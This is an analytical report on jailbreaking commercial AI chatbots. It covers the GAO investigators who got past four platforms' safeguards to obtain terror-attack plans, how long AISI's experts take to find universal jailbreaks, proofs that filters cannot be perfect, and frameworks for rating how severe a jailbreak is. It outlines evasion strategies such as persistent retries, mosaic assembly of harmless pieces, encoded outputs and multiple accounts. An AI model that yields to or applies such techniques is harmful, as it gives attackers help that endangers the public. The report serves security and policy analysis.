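MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO investigators randomly assigned two of four platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards intervened on all four, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the resulting plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them largely viable. The GAO withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which platform had produced which plan.

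The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match the event it depended on. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and for safety reasons they didn't test every instruction. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' additions.

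A safeguard's success rate per prompt can be misleading. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that one company had defended its safeguards by sorting more than 300 of the investigators' prompts by outcome (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). A third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third a redirection to something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards seem to have worked nearly every time. But the investigators still got what they wanted, and Walsh concluded that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work". An attacker can keep trying after hundreds of refusals, and can assemble a plan from answers that each look harmless.

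Safeguards outside the conversation did little to stop the testing. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the tests had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or faults.

The GAO ran one trial on each of four platforms. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance, that the results captured one point in time, and that they couldn't support a ranking of the platforms. Even pooled, four successes in four trials are compatible with a method that fails about half the time. Such a small sample would be a serious weakness in a study of how often safeguards fail. It matters much less for the GAO's main finding, that a determined person could get past each platform's safeguards, because one success on each is enough to establish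 that. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

Anthropic's better objection was that the GAO hadn't compared its investigators with people working without AI. The tests therefore can't show what the jailbreak let someone do that other tools didn't already allow. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it hadn't set out to measure whether AI made the planning faster.

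The models tested are also out of date. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies said they had since improved their products. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 earlier responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests is not a full test, because a real attacker would change the next message after a new refusal.

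SpaceXAI gave a different explanation, saying that it varies moderation by account type and considers paid American accounts, which the GAO used, lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If so, other Grok users may face stricter safeguards than the investigators did, but an attacker in the United States could get the looser ones by paying for a subscription.

The GAO succeeded with Claude and ChatGPT while FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 and Sol, partly because they tested different model versions and partly because they had different goals. FAR.AI wanted one technique that worked on most of 72 requests, while each GAO investigator needed help with a single plan and had hours to react to refusals. Many real attackers are in the same position as the GAO investigators and don't need a universal jailbreak.

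### How long experts need

The longest series of results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. It measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, defines this as a repeatable way to get harmful and accurate information through the many interactions that a real project would need. This requirement is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, because the answers must be accurate.

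AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But finding one was taking longer, at least for some models and subjects. For biological misuse, the time required rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Davies gives a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42, so he is probably describing the same two models.

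This is a large improvement, but it concerned only biology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents it as a 40-fold improvement between model generations and omits that limit. Davies contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their strongest defences on a few subjects, which may be one reason the GAO's investigators got as far as they did with explosives and the electrical grid.

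Seven hours of work would discourage someone acting on impulse, but a criminal group can easily spare a specialist for a day, and needs to do so only once if the technique keeps working. Most people would take far longer, though, because AISI's staff attack models for a living. Those staff have presumably also improved with practice, in which case the defences strengthened by more than the 40-fold figure suggests.

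More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since the two companies whose models withstood its attacks had been building layered safeguards for more than a year. Models with openly available weights, which lack the outer layers of safeguards, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

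AISI's published times predate Fable 5 and Sol, so they don't show how long its experts would need to break either one. But they make FAR.AI's zeros less reassuring. AISI had worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI by then, and its experts had eventually broken every system they tried.

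## Whether complete prevention is possible

AISI's experts jailbroke every system they tried, but that doesn't show whether a better-built one would resist them. People often confuse three claims about prevention. The first is that no model is jailbreak-proof today. The second, which is much stronger, is that no useful model ever could be. The third, which developers mostly rely on, is that they can make jailbreaks too difficult for most attackers. This could be true even if perfect protection is impossible.

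On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that perfect jailbreak resistance was "not currently possible" for any provider. Its 30 June post calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, which includes future models.

There is strong evidence that today's models can be jailbroken. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023 and has kept finding jailbreaks in newer ones. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that bypassed every safeguard on the public version. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, says AISI also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the article gets the institute's name wrong, so it is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but the narrow one from Amazon shows that the model wasn't jailbreak-proof.

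A record like this can't establish that every future model will fail too. For that, people turn to mathematical proofs.

### The limits of training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training alone can protect a model against hostile prompts. They treat the trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

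P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to each possible text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that its bad and good parts give to that text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training makes α very small.

A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt that is more typical of the bad part shifts weight towards it. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will make the whole model behave almost like its bad part:

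(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε sets how close "almost" has to be. Because α appears inside a logarithm, better training lengthens the required prompt surprisingly little. If β is 10, within the range the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models, making bad behaviour a million times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. Having the model write a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than a sentence. Conversation helps the defender somewhat more, because the model's own refusals become part of the text and make good behaviour more likely.

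Wolf and colleagues' proof treats a model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with α as the weight of the bad part. The proof requires that α be above zero and that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. It also assumes a model with fixed weights and no separate filter. Wolf and colleagues point out that a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but the cap might have to be very tight because the prompt length needed to elicit bad behavior grows only logarithmically as α shrinks.

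They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can separate the two parts of a real model, so they fine-tuned a stand-in for the bad one. The model lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But the experiments measured traits such as agreeableness. A model can become disagreeable and still get the chemistry of a nerve agent wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether a jailbroken model would give accurate help.

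The theorem would no longer rule out complete prevention if a developer removed the dangerous ability entirely, which would make α zero, or put a filter around the model. Two other papers are about filters.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that block text for its meaning rather than for particular words. Part of its argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide whether any given program's behaviour has a certain property, unless every program has the property or none does. This limit applies to a filter that must decide whether code written by a model is malicious.

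Rice's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. The same theoretical limit applies to virus scanners, which people still find useful.

Their other proof covers texts of limited length, which includes all real texts. It assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it. A filter that checks only the model's output has no information about which codes the reader knows, so any harmless-looking text could be an encoded forbidden one. To be consistent, the filter must block everything or nothing.

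This proof assumes that the model can encode its answer however the user asks. In 2023 models often made mistakes doing this. The assumption is more plausible now, given Zhu and colleagues' finding that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. However, Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that checks the request as well as the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks both. The attacker then has to disguise the instructions too, and if they are complicated enough, working out what they do is again the problem of judging programs.

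Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic" attacks, in which a user collects harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and combines them elsewhere. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can reliably stop this. The attack is least useful to novices, because the user must know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. The user also learns less from the model as the pieces get smaller.

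A model limited to a list of pre-approved answers could be safe from jailbreaks, at least if the developer had also checked every combination of those answers. But it would work like a large lookup table, and hardly anyone would pay for it. The claim that complete prevention is impossible is therefore about models that can write new text.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) start from the practical constraint that a filter normally has to use much less computation than the model it protects. They argue that an equally powerful filter could be used in place of the model, but one would then need a way to ensure the filter was safe.

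Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. A standard version asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and has a shortcut. Everybody else has to square r over and over, t times, and adding more computers doesn't speed this up. (That nobody will find a faster method is an assumption, though a common one in cryptography.)

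Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a set of hostile prompts that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish from the innocent ones. Each hostile prompt hides its instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

The theorem's main weakness is that it concerns a model built specifically to recover and obey hidden instructions, and doesn't show that Fable 5 or any other commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues admit the example may be contrived, but they say cryptographers have learned to take contrived weaknesses seriously. A flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain had once looked purely theoretical, but in 2016 a thief exploited it to take more than $60 million.

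One proof about filters that check answers applies even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In that proof, harm depends on a test that neither the model nor the filter can run. This is realistic for some harms, such as a business plan whose damage shows up only after a company adopts it, but it poorly describes a working exploit, which an expert can often recognise on sight.

The proofs cover only filters that sit outside the model. Anthropic's newest safeguards include probes that read the model's internal activations, so the proofs don't apply to them. The probes aren't necessarily safe, though. Cunningham and colleagues, who built them, write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

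Together, the three papers suggest that no one is likely to prove a general-purpose model safe against every possible prompt. None covers a complete modern system, which combines refusal training, probes, filters that check requests and answers together, and staff who can close accounts. They also don't estimate how often attackers would succeed against such a system or what it would cost them. The claim that prevention is impossible in principle is therefore plausible but unproven for deployed systems.

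### The dual-use problem

A simpler reason to doubt that filters can be perfect, which doesn't depend on cryptography, is that harmful and legitimate requests can be identical. Suppose two people paste the same code into a model and ask it to find the security flaws. One maintains the software and wants to repair it, while the other wants to break in. The correct answer is the same for both. A filter that examines only the text must treat them alike, however capable it is, so it will either allow the attacker's request or block the maintainer's.

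AISI calls cyber abilities "inherently dual-use", and its tests of them include finding vulnerabilities in code. Better training data can reduce mistakes on requests whose wording reveals their purpose, but it can't help when the purpose isn't in the text.

Someone who asks a model to repair code can still learn where its vulnerabilities are, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. A rule that allows fixing bugs but forbids looking for vulnerabilities is therefore very hard to enforce. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak exploited roughly this gap.

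Removing the ability from the model would stop the attacker, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem would no longer apply. But defenders, the people Anthropic built Project Glasswing for, would lose the ability too.

The remaining options are to use information from outside the conversation, by vetting and monitoring accounts, or to have the model refuse less, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.1. A rule that allows finding flaws but not exploiting them is easier to enforce, but it still blocks penetration testers.

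### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Even where harmful and harmless requests look different, a filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A very good filter might miss 1% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would stop 99 harmful requests and let 1 through, but it would also block about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in a thousand would be correct.

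Suppose the developer made the filter stricter, cutting misses to 0.1% but raising wrongful blocks to 1%. One harmful request would then get through every ten days, but the filter would block a million harmless requests a day. Most companies would stop tightening the filter at some point, because their customers would leave. The error rates could also be much worse in practice for dual-use requests, where even a human reviewer may not know whether a request is harmful.

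The other calculation concerns a single persistent attacker. As the previous section showed, someone with a 1% chance per independent attempt has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Account bans and related failures change this a great deal:

| Invented case | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts, no bans | 95% |
| One account, closed after 20 attempts | 18% |
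| 15 accounts, each closed after 20 attempts | 95% |
| 300 attempts, but only 1 attacker in 10 has a method that can work, with a 10% chance each time | 10% |

Bans help only if attackers can't easily open new accounts, so identity checks matter as much as detection. In the last case, the average chance of success on a first attempt is still 1%, but nine in ten attackers will fail however often they try, because their attempts all fail for the same reason. Closing an account after 20 attempts would make little difference here, since the remaining one in ten would usually have succeeded by then.

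Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, and after one fails, the next may be more or less likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how the network equipment company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate was nearly 25% in conversations, about nine times the rate for single prompts. It would take around ten independent tries to produce such a rise, but Cisco's conversations averaged about five attacks each, so adapting to the model's replies probably helped.

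Attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in multi-turn conversations than with single prompts. Nova 2 Lite gave in fairly often to single prompts, but against attackers who could adapt over a conversation it had the lowest attack success rate of all the models, about 8%. Independent retries could never lower an attacker's chance of success. One possible explanation for the drop is the effect in Wolf and colleagues' theory, where early refusals make later ones more likely. The two rates are only roughly comparable, though, because a multi-turn attack isn't a single prompt repeated.

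### The case for making misuse rare

Optimists reply that computer security has never depended on perfection. Banks and email providers run software with undiscovered flaws, and they protect it by making attacks difficult, detecting the ones that succeed and fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. Glukhov and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own impossibility results, and recommend treating harmful output as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of waiting for a filter that can correctly judge every output.

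Attacks do seem to take longer against better defences. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found four jailbreaks of the older Constitutional Classifiers that worked on all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. A single jailbreak is weak evidence about the average time, but it fits the rising times that AISI has reported.

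OpenAI adds in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies the model) that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. To use invented numbers again, if an attack needs five steps and each has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, the whole attack succeeds about once in 3,000 tries, assuming the barriers fail independently. A universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards at every step at once would raise the chance back to 20%, which is why both companies worry most about that kind.

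Developers can also fix jailbreaks faster than flaws in ordinary software, because they can update a hosted model's classifiers for every user at once. Davies describes AISI working with OpenAI and Anthropic by finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. After the June order, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles new variations of the technique.

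One company's safeguards can also push attackers to other companies' models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an attacker whom one model refuses "can simply move to the next one", and FAR.AI estimates that two of the four models it tested cost under $300 to break. The strongest safeguards therefore add little protection unless the best-protected model can do something harmful that the others can't.

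The optimists' case is strongest for crimes such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where each success does limited damage and criminals need repeated access. A developer that catches most of these criminals within days prevents most of the harm. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because a single good answer might be all the help a user needs. If a developer detected the conversation a week later, it could close the account and fix the classifier, but the user would still have the answer.

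## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers expect some jailbreaks to get through, so they need to know which ones to worry about. Knowing that someone has jailbroken Fable 5 isn't enough, because that person may have got it to explain a harmless bug inside the safety margin or to write ransomware. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether anybody gained unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

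That works well after an attack. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, it has usually had no consequences yet, so the developer has to estimate them. The estimate depends on what an attacker could do with the jailbreak that they couldn't do before, and on how likely attackers are to find it and get it working. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the industry had no agreed way to make this estimate, so developers couldn't tell which reports were most urgent and governments had no standard for when to act.

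### The Frontier Model Forum's four scores

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale.

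| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing models or tools | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | Works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A very knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
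| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Graders add the scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

Adding the scores for each factor makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed amount. If one point meant three times the risk, a jailbreak that scored two points higher would be nine times as serious. But a 0 on one factor leaves the risk implied by the others unchanged instead of reducing it to nothing, so addition overstates the risk when a jailbreak offers attackers nothing new.

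Suppose a popular jailbreak only unlocks help that people can get elsewhere, but it works for every kind of attack, needs no skill and is all over the internet. It scores 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. An obscure jailbreak unlocks a model's full ability at one kind of attack, but only for an expert who has spent weeks developing it. It scores 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. Adding the scores makes the popular jailbreak look far more serious, although blocking it would hardly slow anyone down.

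The framework deals with this by using capability gain to set both a ceiling and a floor for the rest of the scoring. A jailbreak that adds nothing can't get a high rating just because it is popular, and one that adds a great deal can't get a low rating because it is obscure. The floor is sensible because a jailbreak that only one expert knows today may be on a public forum next month.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better than they do. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usage policies and ordinary security practice.

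The descriptions of 0 and 3 can overlap. If someone removes every safeguard from a weak model, the jailbreak fits the description of a 3 because the model becomes as capable as it would be without safeguards. It also fits the description of a 0 because the model still can't do anything that other tools can't. The correct rating is presumably 0, since the purpose is to measure what the attacker gains.

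### Why the baseline moves

Graders compare a jailbreak with the tools available on the day they rate it, so the same jailbreak can get a lower score as other models improve. A draft scale that Anthropic published in July uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw when it became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have earned a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same discovery earns a zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

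A rating therefore needs a date. An unfixed jailbreak can drop from high to low because a rival released a better model, and two jailbreaks with the same score, one from 2026 and one from 2028, may unlock very different abilities. The ratings are fine for deciding what to fix this week, but they are a poor way to tell whether jailbreaks are becoming more dangerous over the years, because the scale shifts as models improve.

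### From Anthropic's criteria to a shared scale

The Forum's four factors closely match the criteria Anthropic proposed on 30 June, which were capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Anthropic was then drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Tom's Hardware found the two schemes strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. All four companies belong to the Forum, so the two schemes seem very likely to have a common origin.

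The July draft turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

The draft also separates skill at hacking, which falls under capability gain, from skill at using language models, which falls under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak may take great ingenuity to prompt and still produce nothing that would help a competent hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain too. If the model produces fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still has to supply the expertise to work out which three.

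In Anthropic's draft, graders rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain. Otherwise, they add up the four scores and may then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer can't quickly fix the jailbreak. The Forum's version ties the limits to capability gain instead, which seems to give graders less discretion.

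### Comparison with scores for software flaws

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams use these scores to decide what to patch first. TechRadar's *Security experts flag another worrying issue with Anthropic AI systems* (2025) reports that a flaw in MCP Inspector, an Anthropic tool for software developers, scored 9.4, which counts as critical. Combined with an old browser bug, the flaw let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic learned of it in April 2025 and released a fix in June.

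CVSS and the Forum's framework both combine the damage an attacker can do with how easily they can do it. But the basic CVSS score doesn't depend on what other tools the attacker has. The MCP Inspector flaw would still have scored 9.4 if attackers had known three other ways into the same computer, whereas a jailbreak can get the lowest rating if attackers have other ways to get the same result.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 also endangers people who may never have used the model, whereas a software flaw mainly endangers whoever runs the software. Those users can install a patch, but only Anthropic can fix the jailbreak. Anthropic's fix is less certain than a patch because the blocked ability stays in the model.

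Some scoring systems for jailbreaks don't consider capability gain at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, has this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, BM is the share of models it works on, and RT is the share of subjects it can be adapted to. FD is the fidelity of the output, meaning how much of the prohibited content the model gives. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

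This formula suits someone who wants to know how many developers have a problem to fix, but its scores can move in the opposite direction from ratings under the Forum's framework. If every company's model gives the same answer, 0DIN's score goes up, while the capability gain may go down because the answer is so easy to get.

### What Amazon's researchers reportedly found

The report that led to the June order is a good test case for the framework because people who know about it describe it very differently. Amazon has said almost nothing in public. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". Amazon had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud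 business lost the models in the cut-off.

The most serious description comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had reached portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Three days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cited several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams write such code to check that a flaw is real and that the repair works, but an attacker can use it as a starting point.

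According to Nolan's summary, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The summary has no details of what the model produced. The administration also made a stronger claim, which CNN reported, that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 capabilities at the level of Mythos.

Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, described a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first account is consistent with this, but it left out the exploit code, which was apparently the part of the report that worried Amazon most.

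Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The Miami Herald, citing an interview with another newspaper, reported that she described a way past Fable's guardrails to Mythos's broader capabilities. Her direct quotes to Axios are better evidence than this second-hand paraphrase.

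The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. The two models are the same underneath, so any jailbreak of Fable 5 in a sense reaches part of Mythos, even if it yields only a routine bug fix.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic mainly argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

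Some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter to the government, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, the signatories argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Most signatories probably hadn't seen Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about what models can do in general than about this jailbreak.

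Anthropic's comparison leaves some room for doubt, because Anthropic doesn't say in the post how many attempts each model had or whether it pointed the models towards the faulty code. Both could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 finds a certain flaw in 90% of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 10%. Given ten independent attempts, the weaker model has about a 65% chance of finding it, so both models "can" find the flaw. But if each attempt also produces twenty false alarms, someone using the weaker model has up to 200 to check.

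The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If these were already known, as Anthropic said on 12 June, the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that nobody knew about. The technique may be capable of more dangerous results than those the researchers obtained.

Anthropic's 30 June description of the unlocked behaviour as routine defensive work is also in some tension with its own rules. The list it published in July counts finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk, but puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block. A simple proof of concept is far from a finished weapon, so Anthropic could reasonably call this one low-risk. Still, the list suggests that the exploit code was the more serious part of the report.

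### Scoring the Amazon report

The scores below are estimates based on the Forum's descriptions of 0 and 3. A 1 seems fair for scope, because a request to find and fix flaws would probably work on other codebases, but finding a flaw and demonstrating it are closely related tasks. Ease of deployment also gets a 1, because somebody would still have to turn the results into an attack. Ease of discovery gets a 2, because the technique wasn't public but apparently looked like an ordinary request. These three scores add up to 4 whichever account is used, and only the score for capability gain changes.

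| Account of the jailbreak | Capability gain | Sum | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Moussouris: routine work that other models can do | 0 | 4 | Lowest, because of the ceiling |
| People familiar with Amazon's concerns: proofs of concept | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | Lowest to middling, depending on whether other tools could write them |
| The administration: Mythos-level capabilities | 3 | 7 | High or critical, helped by the floor |
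| Amazon's public statement | No details to score | – | – |

The rating depends almost entirely on whether an attacker could have got the same help from another model without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple, which would raise the other scores because a simple technique is easier to find and use. But if the attacker gains no capability, the rating stays at the lowest level.

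The June jailbreak is hard to score for discoverability under Anthropic's draft because it seems to fit both ends of the scale. A technique gets the highest score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. SecurityBrief UK mentions a middle level for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find, and this level is probably the closest fit.

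One unconfirmed report could affect the likelihood scores. Nolan writes that, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion were correct, attackers could clearly use the technique, but its seriousness would still depend on what they had gained from it.

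An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had reached. That claim is about the whole model, so it would support rating the jailbreak's capability gain as high only if the jailbreak reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but one dangerous technique can still get past strong safeguards.

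An independent laboratory could test whether the jailbroken model is better at finding flaws in code than weaker models are. It would give every model the same code, containing flaws that none of them had seen, with the same budget and number of attempts. It would then compare how many real flaws each model found and how many false alarms a person had to check.

### Objections to the framework

Developers will probably do much of the grading themselves, and they have a reason to give their own jailbreaks low scores. The Forum isn't neutral either, since AI companies support it and Amazon and Anthropic are members. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

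A shared scale at least makes a developer's own grade easier to challenge. A critic can accept three of the scores and dispute the fourth, which is more useful than arguing over whether a jailbreak is "serious". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, so a rival could check a grade. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. But the public usually can't check a grade, because publishing the technique would help attackers.

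The choice of baseline is just as easy to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) said that how to set baselines for the risks of frontier models was still "an open question". Governments may use different baselines. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't compare its baseline with the industry's.

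The rating depends especially on whether the baseline includes other models that attackers can jailbreak, such as the two that FAR.AI broke cheaply. If graders count what those models can do once jailbroken, one company's poor safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Those lower ratings may be accurate, but if every developer used them to justify leaving its own jailbreaks unfixed, attackers would have plenty of models to choose from. The Forum advises that a jailbreak rated zero still needs attention, but this helps only if developers follow the advice.

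Rating jailbreaks one at a time can also understate how serious they are in combination. The same is true of software flaws. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, describes how an Anthropic model combined several weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser. One let a malicious page corrupt the browser's memory, and others helped the attack escape the sandbox that normally contains such damage. An attacker could similarly use one narrow jailbreak to find a flaw, another to write the exploit and a third to hide the intrusion. Each might score a 0 for scope, but together they would work much like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise a jailbreak's rating when it combines with other unfixed ones, but graders have to notice the connection first.

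Scope may carry too much weight for another reason. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects. An attacker who wants to break into one hospital doesn't need a technique that also works on banks. The floor on capability gain partly addresses this, because a narrow jailbreak that adds a lot of capability can't fall to the bottom of the scale.

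The framework covers only cyber misuse, so it doesn't apply to the explosives plan that the GAO's investigators obtained, or to a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen. Some systems have a wider range, such as 0DIN's, which covers illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Applying the Forum's framework to biology would require changing how it rates jailbreaks, as well as adding new examples. Scope and ease of deployment should probably count for much less there, since a single answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

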